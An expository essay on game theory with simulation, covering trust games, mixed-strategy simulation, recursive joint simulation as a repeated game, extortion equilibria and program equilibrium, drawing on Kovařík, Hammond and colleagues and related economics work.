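When *a* = 10, *b* = 20, *r* = 10, *t* = 30 and *c* = 1, the trustee betrays 5 per cent of the time and the truster simulates two times in three. The truster's payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 and the trustee's is 10. Out of 60 encounters, on average, 57 go well, simulation exposes a planned betrayal in two, and the truster suffers a betrayal in one. The same formulas give the figures Kovařík and colleagues report for Alice and Bobble, in which Bobble betrays 7 per cent of the time, Alice simulates five times in six, and Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

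Some betrayal has to remain because simulation costs money. If the trustee never betrayed, the truster would learn nothing from simulating and would trust blindly to save the cost. But a trustee that expects blind trust does better by betraying. The truster can't simulate every time either, because the trustee would then always honour the trust and simulating would waste money.

Each player's probabilities keep the other player indifferent, so changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behaviour. If the cost of simulation falls from 1 to 0.1, the truster still simulates two times in three, but the trustee betrays only 0.5 per cent of the time and the truster's payoff rises to 9.85. If the reward for betrayal rises from 30 to 100, the trustee betrays no more often than before, but the truster simulates nine times in ten. The trustee's payoff stays at 10 in both cases. In this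 model, the trustee therefore has a reason to lower the cost enough for the truster to deal with it at all, but no reason to lower the cost further.

The old outcome, in which the truster walks away, also survives as an equilibrium. If the trustee betrays at least nine times in ten, the chance of finding that it will honour is too small to justify a simulation costing 1, so the truster walks away. The trustee then gets 0 whatever it planned, so it has no reason to change. Making simulation possible therefore allows trust without guaranteeing it. The truster would always simulate, and the trustee would have to honour, only if someone subsidised simulation so that the truster earned something by running it.

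Such a subsidy is hard to arrange. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) note that a truster paid to analyse a program would be tempted to do the job carelessly and keep the money.

### How far the result extends

Kovařík and colleagues define a *generalised trust game* as one in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could openly commit to a single action. They prove that if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, every such game gains an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than all the original ones. As a technical condition, the theorem requires that when the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, they all give the other player the same payoff.

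The typical equilibrium in the proof resembles the one above. The simulated player usually takes the action it would have committed to, but occasionally takes a tempting alternative. The simulator sometimes simulates and otherwise replies as if the other player had committed. As the cost of simulation approaches zero, so does the rate of deviation.

Two features of the trust game hold in any game with simulation. Whenever the simulator randomizes between simulating and other actions, the expected benefit of the information equals its cost (in the example, a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 20 is worth 1). Except at a finite number of threshold costs, any equilibrium can be adjusted to a small change in cost by changing only the other player's probabilities, which vary linearly with the cost.

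Simulation can also make a game easier to analyse if it reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly. In that case, if the payoffs contain no coincidences, such as ties, each player in every equilibrium either picks one action or mixes between two. A computer can find all these equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. With such coincidences, a game with simulation can be as hard to solve as any game of similar size. It is then also hard, in the worst case, to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one.

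### When simulation backfires

Lack of trust is only one of the things that can keep two players from a better outcome. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can't help the simulated player. For example, if one player picks a number and the other tries to guess it, the first player does not want to share their source code.

The simulator can also lose. Here Row can simulate Column, and Row's payoff comes first:

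| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column does better with Left whatever Row does. Row replies with Down, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Column expects Row to simulate it, it prefers Right, because Row would answer Left with Down, giving Column 1, and Right with Up, giving Column 2. Row then gets at most 1. If simulating reduces Row's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which Column plays Right 95 per cent of the time and Row simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up. On average, Row gets 0.95 and Column gets 2.

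Row can choose not to simulate, but it would be better off if everyone knew it couldn't simulate. The original equilibrium still exists as long as simulation isn't subsidized, so the harm depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which simulation leaves both players worse off. One player, the founder, invites the other to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. The partner would keep its share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. If the founder guessed the password and emptied the account, the founder would end up with 200 and the partner with −10. But there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means jail and a payoff of −999. Without simulation, the founder doesn't guess and the business goes ahead. If simulation is cheap, the founder can learn the password by simulating the partner and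 then empty the account. The partner foresees this and turns down the invitation, so neither player earns the 100.

An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium only if the information from simulating would be worth no more than it costs. The walk-away outcome in the trust game meets this condition because the trustee always betrays, so simulation would reveal nothing new. The good outcome here does not, because the password is random and knowing it is worth about 100 to the founder.

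In another of their examples, both players do best when simulation is expensive but affordable. Bob chooses between the startup and an unfair guessing game that almost always transfers 150 from Alice to him. Without simulation, Bob would pick the guessing game, so Alice refuses to play. If simulation were free, Alice would win the guessing game and also steal the password, so Bob would refuse to play. When simulation costs 101, stealing the password isn't enough to justify it, but the risk of the guessing game makes Alice simulate about a quarter of the time. Bob nearly always chooses the startup, and the expected payoffs are nearly 100 for Alice and about 75 for Bob.

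So we can't assume that transparency between AI agents is good for them. It helps in the trust game because the truster wants to know only whether the trustee will honour that trust. If the simulation also reveals passwords or bargaining limits, the simulated party has a good reason to avoid the interaction.

### Simulators that learn only the odds

The results so far assume that simulation predicts the outcome of any random choice the program makes. This is plausible if the copy and the original use the same random numbers, but it fails if the program has a source of randomness that the simulator can't reproduce. Suppose a truster in the example above always runs one simulation and trusts if the copy honours. A program that honours with probability *h*, independently on each run, then earns *h*(10*h* + 30(1 − *h*)) = 30*h* − 20*h*² on average. The maximum is 11.25, at *h* = 3/4, compared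 with 10 for always honouring.

A more thorough simulator might read the code or run it many times and so learn the probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues call this *mixed-strategy simulation*, since it reveals the program's mixed strategy but not the action it will take. *Pure-strategy simulation* reveals the action itself. One might expect accurate probabilities to be nearly as useful, but in the basic trust game they are of no use at all:

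1. Suppose the trustee is about to submit a program that always honours. A program that honours 99 per cent of the time would earn it more. A truster who simulates will still trust this program, because doing so is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7.
2. The same reasoning applies until the program honours only two times in three, where trusting is worth exactly 0. The trustee can go this low because a truster who has already simulated can't recover the cost by walking away.
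3. The truster then gains nothing from trusting after a simulation and has paid 1 for it, so it doesn't simulate.
4. That leaves the original game, in which the truster walks away.

This slide depends on the assumption that the simulator always plays its best reply. It would stop at the first step if the truster could commit to rejecting any program that might betray. It would also stop there if all programs had to be deterministic, because the two kinds of simulation would then reveal the same thing.

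Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that the gain disappears in every game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, provided that it never picks a response when another would be better for both players. The trust game is one of these games, since the trustee acts only after receiving the money. The simulated player can plan to respond harshly to every move except the one it wants, and to respond to that one in a way that gives the simulator no more than it could guarantee itself anyway. Paying for a simulation would then leave the simulator worse off.

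They show that it is NP-hard in general to determine whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium better than all the original ones. This holds whether "better" means a higher payoff for both players, for one of them, or for the two combined. The proof combines a game in which simulation makes a good outcome possible with one in which it is hard to tell whether an equally good outcome was already available. They therefore look for specific kinds of games in which simulation helps, and find three.

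**Partial trust.** Suppose full trust gives each player 20 if the trustee honours it, but if the trustee betrays it, the truster loses 100 and the trustee gains 100. The truster can also trust partially, for example by keeping the money somewhere safer but more highly taxed. Partial trust gives each player 10 if the trustee honours it, but if the trustee betrays it, the truster loses 25 and the trustee gains 25. The trustee's program can't tell which kind of trust it has received. If the program honours with probability *h*, the truster's expected payoff is 120*h* − 100 from full trust and 35*h* − 25 from partial trust. Full trust is the better reply only if *h* is at least 15/17, or about 88 per cent. The trustee profits much more from full trust, so it honours with exactly that probability, and the truster still expects to gain about 5.9.

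In equilibrium, the trustee usually submits this 88 per cent program and occasionally one that always betrays. The truster sometimes simulates and otherwise gives partial trust. If simulation costs 2, the trustee submits the program that always betrays 8 per cent of the time, and the truster simulates about 31 per cent of the time. The expected payoffs are about 3.4 for the truster and 17.2 for the trustee. The general theorem requires that some level of partial trust offer a better ratio of gain to possible loss than full trust (here 10 to 25, against 20 to 100), and that the trustee value full trust highly enough.

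One game combines trust with coordination. Two players choose between two joint projects, or opt out for a payoff of 1. If they choose different projects, both get 0. If they choose the same one, they play a trust game. Each gets 20 if the simulator trusts its partner and the partner honours that trust. If the simulator walks away instead, it gets 9 on one project or 10 on the other, but its partner loses 99. Without simulation, the partner would betray the simulator if trusted, so the simulator would walk away, and both players therefore opt out at the start.

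Mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium in which the partner usually chooses the simulator's preferred project and honours just often enough to be trusted. It occasionally chooses the other project, which gives the simulator a reason to give up some payoff to run a simulation and learn which project was chosen. The partner can still push the simulator's payoff down to what it would get by walking away from the project, but for the simulator's preferred project that is 10, compared with 1 from opting out.

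**Privacy.** In the startup game, mixed-strategy simulation reveals only that the partner picks a password at random, so the account stays safe. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues add a password to the partial-trust game to construct a game in which mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off but pure-strategy simulation doesn't. Every equilibrium of an original game remains an equilibrium when mixed-strategy simulation becomes available, because simulating a player who always submits the same program reveals nothing new.

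### The economics of observing a commitment

Economists asked what makes a commitment effective long before anyone applied the question to AI agents. In the simplest case, the follower sees the leader's commitment perfectly and at no cost. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are then at least as high as those it could get if both players moved at the same time.

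*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) illustrates the problem of imperfect observation with a game between two firms. The leader chooses a moderate or a large output, and the follower chooses a moderate or a small one.

| | Follower: moderate | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: moderate** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader: large** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

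If the firms choose at the same time, each chooses a moderate output and gets 6. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, the leader chooses a large output and gets 7, while the follower chooses a small output and gets 2.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the follower's observation removes the leader's advantage. A follower who is certain that the leader will choose a large output will treat a signal of moderate output as an error and still choose a small output. But a leader who knows this does better with a moderate output, which earns 10 instead of 7. So the leader can't be certain to choose a large output in equilibrium.

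A cost of observation has a similar effect. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied the case in which the follower must pay to see the leader's action. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, he found that any cost eliminates the value of commitment in every equilibrium without randomisation, because a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to see it. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues treat Vardy's setting as equivalent to pure-strategy simulation, but they ask whether both players gain, while Vardy asked what commitment is worth to the leader. His result also holds in the trust game, where the truster walks away in every equilibrium without randomisation.

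The advantage can return if the leader is slightly unpredictable. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, and that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. The leader's advantage also returns in the firms' game if observation costs 0.1. The leader chooses a large output 95 per cent of the time and a moderate output otherwise. The follower pays to look three times in four and otherwise chooses a small output, and the leader still gets 7. The equilibrium in the trust game is of the same kind, with occasional betrayal in place of the occasional moderate output.

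This fix doesn't seem to work in every game. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard models of competition, a small cost of observation makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, as in quantal-response equilibrium, where players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more.

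Laboratory evidence also suggests that Bagwell's result is a poor guide to behaviour. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which subjects played four versions of a game like his, with signals of different quality. The results for experienced players did not support his prediction.

Other models let a player buy something less than a perfect simulation. In Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv's games with espionage (2004), as Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues describe them, a player pays for a signal that is only probabilistically related to the action the other has chosen. In later work on "oracle games", paying more gives a better chance of learning the action. This imperfect information is closer to what a buyer could expect from testing a complicated AI agent than the perfect simulations of the trust game are. However, spying does not require a copy of the target, whereas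 running a program in a sandbox does.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that commitment loses its value only when the follower is completely certain about the leader, which is rare outside theory. Real followers have doubts about a leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they are willing to pay to observe what the leader does. Similar doubts can protect the truster from the remaining betrayal in the trust game. Suppose faults or malice make one trustee in ten always betray, and the truster can't tell which. If simulating costs 1, it is strictly better than trusting blindly, because it avoids at least a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. There is then an equilibrium in which the truster always simulates, the other trustees always honour, and the truster gets 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 without ever being betrayed. If only 3 per cent of trustees were faulty, the others would have to betray just often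 enough to bring the overall betrayal rate up to 5 per cent.

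## Joint simulations that contain further simulations

The trust game needs only one simulator, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player wants to know what the other will do. Both therefore have to watch a simulation before they move, and watching it must not reveal to them that they are real. A single joint simulation fails this requirement because only the real agents have a screen to watch it on. Kovarik and colleagues remove this difference with recursive joint simulation, in which the simulated agents have a screen too. It shows a further simulation, whose agents may have a screen of their own, and so on.

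### How the device works

The setup consists of any one-shot game and a simulation probability *p* below 1. When the agents arrive, a device simulates their whole situation with probability *p*, including a copy of the device itself. The agents then see every move their copies made in that simulation and in all simulations nested inside it. With probability 1 − *p*, the device runs nothing. In both cases, the agents then choose their moves. The same rule applies at every level, but only the real agents' moves count towards payoffs.

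Without some chance of stopping, each simulation would wait for another inside it, and no agent would ever move. Kovarik and colleagues use a 1 per cent chance of stopping as their example, so *p* is 0.99.

For two agents with programs A and B, the procedure is:

```
play(A, B, p):
    with probability p:   seen = play(A, B, p)
    otherwise:            seen = empty list
    moves = (A(seen), B(seen))
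    return seen with moves added at the end
```

The real payoffs come from the last pair of moves in the list that the outermost call returns.

Suppose the device simulates twice and then stops. The two agents in the deeper simulation see an empty list and choose their moves first, while everyone above them waits. The agents one level up, whose simulation started earlier, then see that pair of moves and choose theirs. The real agents see both pairs and move last.

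An agent observes only the list. If it sees two pairs of moves, it may be real, or it may be a copy one or more levels down. If it is one level down, the real agents will see three pairs. All these decision points belong to one information set, so the agent's strategy assigns one move, or one lottery over moves, to each list it might see.

The average number of simulations is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 when *p* is 0.99 and 1 when *p* is 1/2. The chain never branches, because the agents at each level share one simulation instead of each running their own.

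### A repeated game in reverse

Kovarik and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, meaning that any given strategies earn the same expected payoffs in both. In the repeated game, the players play the original game repeatedly and see all earlier moves. They discount later rounds, so a payoff in the next round is worth *p* times the same payoff now. If the first round is round 0, round *t* has weight (1 − *p*)*p*ᵗ. The factor 1 − *p* makes the weights sum to 1, so a player who gets 3 in every round gets 3 overall.

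The proof uses an intermediate game in which the players repeat the original game. After each round, play continues with probability *p* and otherwise ends. The players receive only the payoff from the last round, and they don't know which round is the last until the game is over.

The first step is to show that paying for the last round has the same effect as discounting:

1. Round *t* is the last if chance continues the game *t* times and then ends it. The probability of this is *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*).
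2. When the players choose their moves in round *t*, they know only the earlier moves. How they play therefore doesn't depend on whether the round will turn out to be the last.
3. Let *v*ₜ be a player's expected payoff from the moves in round *t*, if the game gets that far. The player's expected payoff from the whole game is then the sum of (1 − *p*)*p*ᵗ*v*ₜ over all rounds.
4. That is exactly the discounted sum.

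The second step is to match the rounds with the levels of simulation. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, because its agents have seen no earlier moves. Each level up corresponds to the next round, and real play corresponds to the last round, which alone determines the payoffs. In the repeated game, any sequence of *t* + 1 pairs of moves occurs with probability *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*) multiplied by the probability that the players choose each pair after seeing the earlier ones. In the simulation game, the device must simulate *t* times and then stop, which also has probability *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*), and the agents at each level see the same list of moves that the players would see in the corresponding round. So the sequence has the same probability in both games, and its last pair determines the payoffs in both.

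The device randomly sets the number of levels before anyone moves, whereas in the repeated game, chance determines after each round whether there will be another. This difference in timing gives the agents no information, because none of them can see how many levels are above it.

The second step gives each payoff the same probability in both games, while the first equates only the average payoffs. A player who receives a payoff in every round usually faces a narrower spread of results than one who receives a single payoff.

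Experimental economists had already worked through much the same problem. They can't have people play forever in a laboratory, so they end the game at random and must decide which rounds to pay for. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2013), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, show that paying for all rounds and paying for only the last one both reproduce discounting for risk-neutral players, and that paying for the last round also does so for players with other attitudes to risk. *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games* proves that, for a broad class of such games, paying for the last round is the only scheme that robustly preserves the predicted outcomes. Recursive joint simulation always follows the last-round rule, because no one receives a payoff from anything that happens in a simulation.

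### The folk theorem

The equivalence lets us apply known results about repeated games, the most important of which is the folk theorem. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs from the original game's outcomes. A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that.

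The theorem applies to any number of players and to any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its floor. For any such payoffs, there is a level *p*₀ below 1 such that, for every simulation probability of *p*₀ or more, the game with recursive joint simulation has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs.

The usual construction gives the players a schedule of moves whose payoffs average to the chosen ones. If a player departs from the schedule, the others hold it to its floor payoff in every later round. Here the later rounds are the levels above, so if a copy departs from the schedule, the other players at those levels punish its original.

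In this form, the theorem doesn't require that the other players would want to carry out the punishment when the time came. This doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the punishment is to defect and a player who expects defection does best by defecting too. For the same reason, the device doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both agents plan to defect whatever they see, no copy can gain by cooperating, so permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every value of *p*.

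### Grim trigger

Kovarik and colleagues illustrate cooperation with grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until one sees the other player defect, and always defecting after that. If both agents use it, they cooperate at every level and the real agents get 3 each. But one of them, say Row, might be able to do better with a different strategy.

Suppose Row has watched some number of simulations, all of them cooperative, and is about to move. Under the device's rule Row is real with probability 1 − *p*, however many simulations it has watched. If Row cooperates and keeps to the strategy, the real payoff will be 3 whether this Row is the original or a copy. If Row defects, there are two cases:

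- Row is real, with probability 1 − *p*. Column cooperates, since it has seen no defection, and Row gets 5.
- Row is a copy, with probability *p*. Column will see the defection at the next level up and defect from there to the top. Row can then do no better than defect too, and the real Row gets 1.

Defecting is therefore worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5 − 4*p*, which is at most 3 when *p* is at least 1/2. So Row cooperates as long as its credence in being a copy is at least 1/2.

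| Simulation probability | Average number of simulations | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.04 | 3 |

The calculation comes out the same ex ante. Suppose Row plans, before the game starts, to cooperate until it has watched *m* simulations and to defect from then on. If the device runs fewer than *m*, the plan makes no difference. If it runs exactly *m*, which has probability *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*), the plan gains 2. If it runs more, which has probability *p*ᵐ⁺¹, the plan loses 2. The overall change is

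2*p*ᵐ(1 − *p*) − 2*p*ᵐ⁺¹ = 2*p*ᵐ(1 − 2*p*),

which is negative whenever *p* is above 1/2. From the inside, Row already knows that at least *m* simulations have taken place, so the factor *p*ᵐ drops out. The size of the loss changes but its sign doesn't.

Grim trigger is an equilibrium when *p* is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* is the payoff from mutual defection. If exploiting a cooperator paid 9 instead of 5, *p* would have to be at least 3/4, or three simulations on average. These payoffs don't require a *p* as high as 0.99, which would produce a very large number of nested simulations, although a higher *p* leaves more room for error about the payoffs.

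### What an agent should believe about its depth

For the choice between cooperating and defecting, the statement that Row is real with probability 1 − *p* mostly doesn't depend on a contested rule for counting copies. Kovarik and colleagues prove that an agent that has watched *m* simulations should give probability *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*) to being *n* levels below reality, whatever *m* is. In the repeated game, a player in any round gives the same probability to there being exactly *n* more rounds. So the agent discounts the levels above it as the player would discount future rounds.

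Generalised thirding and double halfing both give this answer. They disagree only where a single run of the game passes through an information set more than once, and that can't happen when an agent chooses its move. The agent knows how many simulations it has watched, and each run contains at most one level whose agents have watched that number. For example, an agent that has watched seven may not know how many levels lie above it, but no other copy of it in the same run has watched seven.

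Single halfing gives a different answer because it favours runs in which the agent acts fewer times. It does so even in ordinary repeated games. Suppose a game lasts one round if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. A single halfer who learns that it is in the first round gives tails a probability of 1/3, although it has forgotten nothing. Kovarik and colleagues count this against the rule. In recursive joint simulation with *p* = 1/2, a single halfer who has watched nothing would give a probability of about 0.72, instead of 0.5, to being real. It would expect nearly 3.9 from defecting, so grim trigger would break down at the deepest level.

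The thirder and double-halfer rules differ more if the device needs an agent's consent before running a simulation. When asked, an agent can't know how many simulations will take place below it, so every agent asked is in the same position. One run can contain many such requests, so a decision to consent would be absentminded, as Kovarik and colleagues note. If everyone consents and *p* is 0.99, a thirder who is asked assigns probability 0.01 to being real. A double halfer assigns about 0.047, because it gives long runs no more weight than short ones of equal probability.

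The difference can change what an agent does. Suppose both agents use grim trigger, and the device asks only Row, at every level, whether to run a simulation. Column can't tell whether Row refused or the device stopped by itself. Row could plan to refuse whenever the device asks, and then defect. The real Row would refuse, so no copy would run, Column would cooperate, and Row would get 5.

A Row that reasons causally from the inside can fail to see this. A causal thirder takes for granted that its other instances consent, so it thinks it is real with probability 1 − *p*. Refusing and then defecting therefore looks worth 5 − 4*p*, just as defecting did before, and it consents. An evidential double halfer reasons that if it refuses now, it refuses every time, so it expects the full 5 from refusing and then defecting. The causal thirder sees no reason to deviate from its plan, even though the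 plan is not the best one ex ante. This can also happen in the absentminded choices discussed earlier.

Letting Column see the refusal solves the problem in this case, because Column can then treat it as a defection and Row gains nothing by refusing. Whether consent undermines cooperation therefore depends on what the other player learns about it. In the March 2024 version, Kovarik and colleagues described several ways of making simulation voluntary and claimed that these did not importantly change the strategic considerations. The latest revision omits that material and discusses consent to each further simulation only in the remark about absentmindedness.

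### Limits on the number of simulations

Real computers have finite resources, and a fixed limit on simulation depth can eliminate cooperation. For example, the device might simulate with probability 0.8 at each level but never run more than three simulations, with both agents knowing this.

1. An agent that has watched three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects.
2. An agent that has watched two is real with probability 0.2. If it is a copy, the agents above it will have watched three, and they will defect whatever it does. Its cooperation would achieve nothing, so it defects too.
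3. The same argument applies to an agent that has watched one simulation, and then to an agent that has watched none.

The agent at the bottom defects even though it thinks it has only a 20 per cent chance of being real. Doubt about being real isn't enough to make an agent cooperate, because a copy also needs an agent above it that will respond to what it does.

To cover such cases, Kovarik and colleagues let the simulation probability vary with depth. If *p*₀ is the chance that the real agents see a simulation, *p*₁ the chance that this simulation contains another, and so on, then the device runs exactly *t* simulations with probability

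*w*ₜ = *p*₀ × *p*₁ × … × *p*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − *p*ₜ).

These are also the weights of the rounds in the equivalent repeated game, provided the simulations are certain to end eventually. If the probability of a further simulation is 0.8 at each of three levels and then 0, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512, which add up to 1. Kovarik and colleagues give these four weights for their example of a limited budget, but they list 0.8 four times among the accompanying probabilities, which would produce five rounds with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and 0.4096. The slip doesn't affect their point that a known limit turns the arrangement into a finitely repeated game, where Prisoner's Dilemma players defect throughout.

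The formula also covers the device described earlier that always runs the same number of simulations: all the weight falls on the last round.

The unravelling is valid, but when the limit is distant, very little is needed to stop it. With *p* at 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 simulations, the device reaches the limit about once in 23,000 runs. If Column uses grim trigger, Row's best response is to cooperate at every level except the thousandth, which raises its expected payoff by less than 0.0001 compared with cooperating at every level. An agent that ignores gains of that size, or suspects that its opponent does, can keep cooperating. The strict prediction of defection would be a poor guide to how such agents behave, as it was for Flood and Dresher's colleagues in their hundred rounds.

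Cooperation can also survive if nobody knows what the limit is. In another example from Kovarik and colleagues, a human overseer has to pull a lever before each simulation and will eventually lose patience and stop. An agent that has watched *m* simulations is real with probability 1 − *p*ₘ, where *p*ₘ is the chance that the overseer pulls the lever again after *m* pulls. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium as long as *p*ₘ never falls below 1/2, even if it declines as *m* grows.

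Some games allow better outcomes even with a known limit. Kovarik and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna on finitely repeated games of this kind. Such a game needs more than one equilibrium, so that the agents in the last round can reward or punish earlier play without acting against their own interests. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also block. If both block, each gets 0, and if only one does, each gets −1. Mutual blocking, which is worse than mutual defection, is then a second equilibrium because a player who stops blocking alone falls from 0 to −1.

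Suppose the device runs one simulation with probability 0.8 and none otherwise. Agents that watch a simulation know that they are real. They can plan to defect if both copies cooperated and to block otherwise, and each will want to carry out this plan if the other does. An agent that has not watched a simulation is real with probability 0.2. It expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from cooperating and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Each player gets 1.4 on average, compared with 1 from mutual defection without the device.

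### Extortion, and whether joining is voluntary

The folk theorem also covers bad agreements. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a grim trigger strategy in which Row demands tribute. Row usually cooperates, but whenever the number of simulations it has watched is divisible by ten, Row defects and Column must still cooperate. If Column ever refuses, Row defects at every level above. With *p* = 0.99, Row collects tribute in real play about 10 per cent of the time and gets 3.21 on average, while Column gets 2.69. Column submits because refusing would leave it with little more than 1.

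If *p* is high enough, some equilibrium has much harsher terms, giving Row 4.3 and Column 1.05. In other games, every player can end up worse off than in any equilibrium of the original game. This happens when the floor is below what the players would ordinarily get, so fear of a severe punishment can keep them following a plan they all dislike.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that in practice the device should usually make everyone better off, even though the theorem permits almost any outcome. To take part, a player has to hand its decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and few players would do that against their will. If the players would otherwise play some equilibrium of the original game, they will join only if they all expect to do better than in that equilibrium.

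The reply deals fairly well with outcomes that are bad for everyone, but it does much less against extortion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the default payoff is 1, and every outcome that the folk theorem covers already gives each player more than 1. Column gains 0.05 by accepting the harsh terms above, so they pass the test. Consent does give Column a chance to bargain. Column can refuse to join unless the terms are fairer, and Row then stands to lose 3.3 while Column stands to lose 0.05. But Row can hold out too, and the device does not determine which of them gives way.

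The reply also assumes that a player who refuses goes back to the default. In the game with blocking, Row could threaten to block unless Column joins on Row's terms. If Column believes the threat, its best response is to block as well, and then Row has no reason to back down. Although each step is voluntary, Column would now accept an agreement worth 0.5, when it would have had 1 if nobody had built the device.

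Refusal protects a player only if it prevents the simulation. In the startup game of Kovařík and colleagues, the partner could decline and did, yet both players were worse off than if simulation had been impossible. Recursive joint simulation is safer in this respect as long as the device needs something from every player. A company that has already published its agent's code, or let customers run it, may have nothing left to withhold.

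Even willing players have to agree on which equilibrium to play, and a player who expects to gain by joining may be wrong. Evidence from ordinary repeated games suggests that this problem is serious and that talking can greatly reduce it. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) had people play repeated games in which both cooperation and defection were equilibria. In one version, ongoing cooperation stayed below 1 per cent. When participants could exchange free-form messages before the game, 95 per cent cooperated at the start and ongoing cooperation rose to 80 per cent. Messages didn't produce lasting cooperation in another version, where cooperation was barely an equilibrium. The participants were people playing real rounds, and programs may behave differently, but the owners of two programs could also talk before submitting them.

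So the argument from consent gives some reason to think that players won't join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than refusing would, but little reason to expect a fair division. The argument is weakest where one side can make refusing worse for the other.

### Donations through a trusted third party

Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which they think the arrangement would work without practical difficulty. Alice and Bob are each considering a donation to the same charity. Each would give a lot if the other did, but worries that the other will leave them to pay. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Each sends her a program that takes the results of the nested simulations as a list of numbers and returns a number between 0 and 100,000. Cecile runs the recursive procedure on the two programs and donates the amounts that the top-level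 copies return.

Suppose Alice and Bob each value a dollar given to the charity at 60 cents, whoever gives it. If both give the full $100,000, the combined donation is worth $120,000 to each of them, so each gains $20,000. If only one gives the full amount and the other gives nothing, the giver loses $40,000 and the other gains $60,000. If neither gives, nothing changes. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of (60 − 20)/(60 − 0) = 2/3, so Cecile can set *p* at 0.7 or 0.8. Alice and Bob can then both submit a program that gives $100,000 unless the list shows that the other's program gave less, in which case it gives nothing. If Alice instead submits a program that never gives, Bob's program gives $100,000 only when Cecile's computer runs no simulation. At *p* = 0.8 this has a probability of 0.2, so Alice would expect 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000, less than the $20,000 she gets by giving.

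A program in this scheme cannot tell whether its output will move any money, because it receives a list, and lists of the same length look the same at every level. Cecile only has to make sure that the program gets no other information, for example through a security flaw that lets it read other parts of her computer.

If Alice and Bob trust Cecile this much, they could just tell her to send each player's money only if the other's arrives. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that other methods exist, some designed for exactly this problem. The case for simulation would be stronger where the players can't easily write down the conditions they care about but can write programs that act on them. It would also be stronger if the players didn't need Cecile. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptographic tools might let the players run the simulation jointly, so that if one of them departs from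 its share of the computation, nobody learns anything. They leave designing such a protocol to future work.

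## Programs that simulate each other

Alice and Bob had to trust Cecile to run their programs. Without such a third party, players can submit programs that read and run each other. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the other programs' source code as input and returns a move in some ordinary game, and these moves determine the payoffs. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could raise its expected payoff by submitting a different one. Preston McAfee studied such games in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

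### Cooperating with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz independently proposed the same program, later called CliqueBot, for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit CliqueBot, even though they meet only once and neither program runs the other.

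Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem using programs that compare texts. These programs can achieve any payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least its floor.

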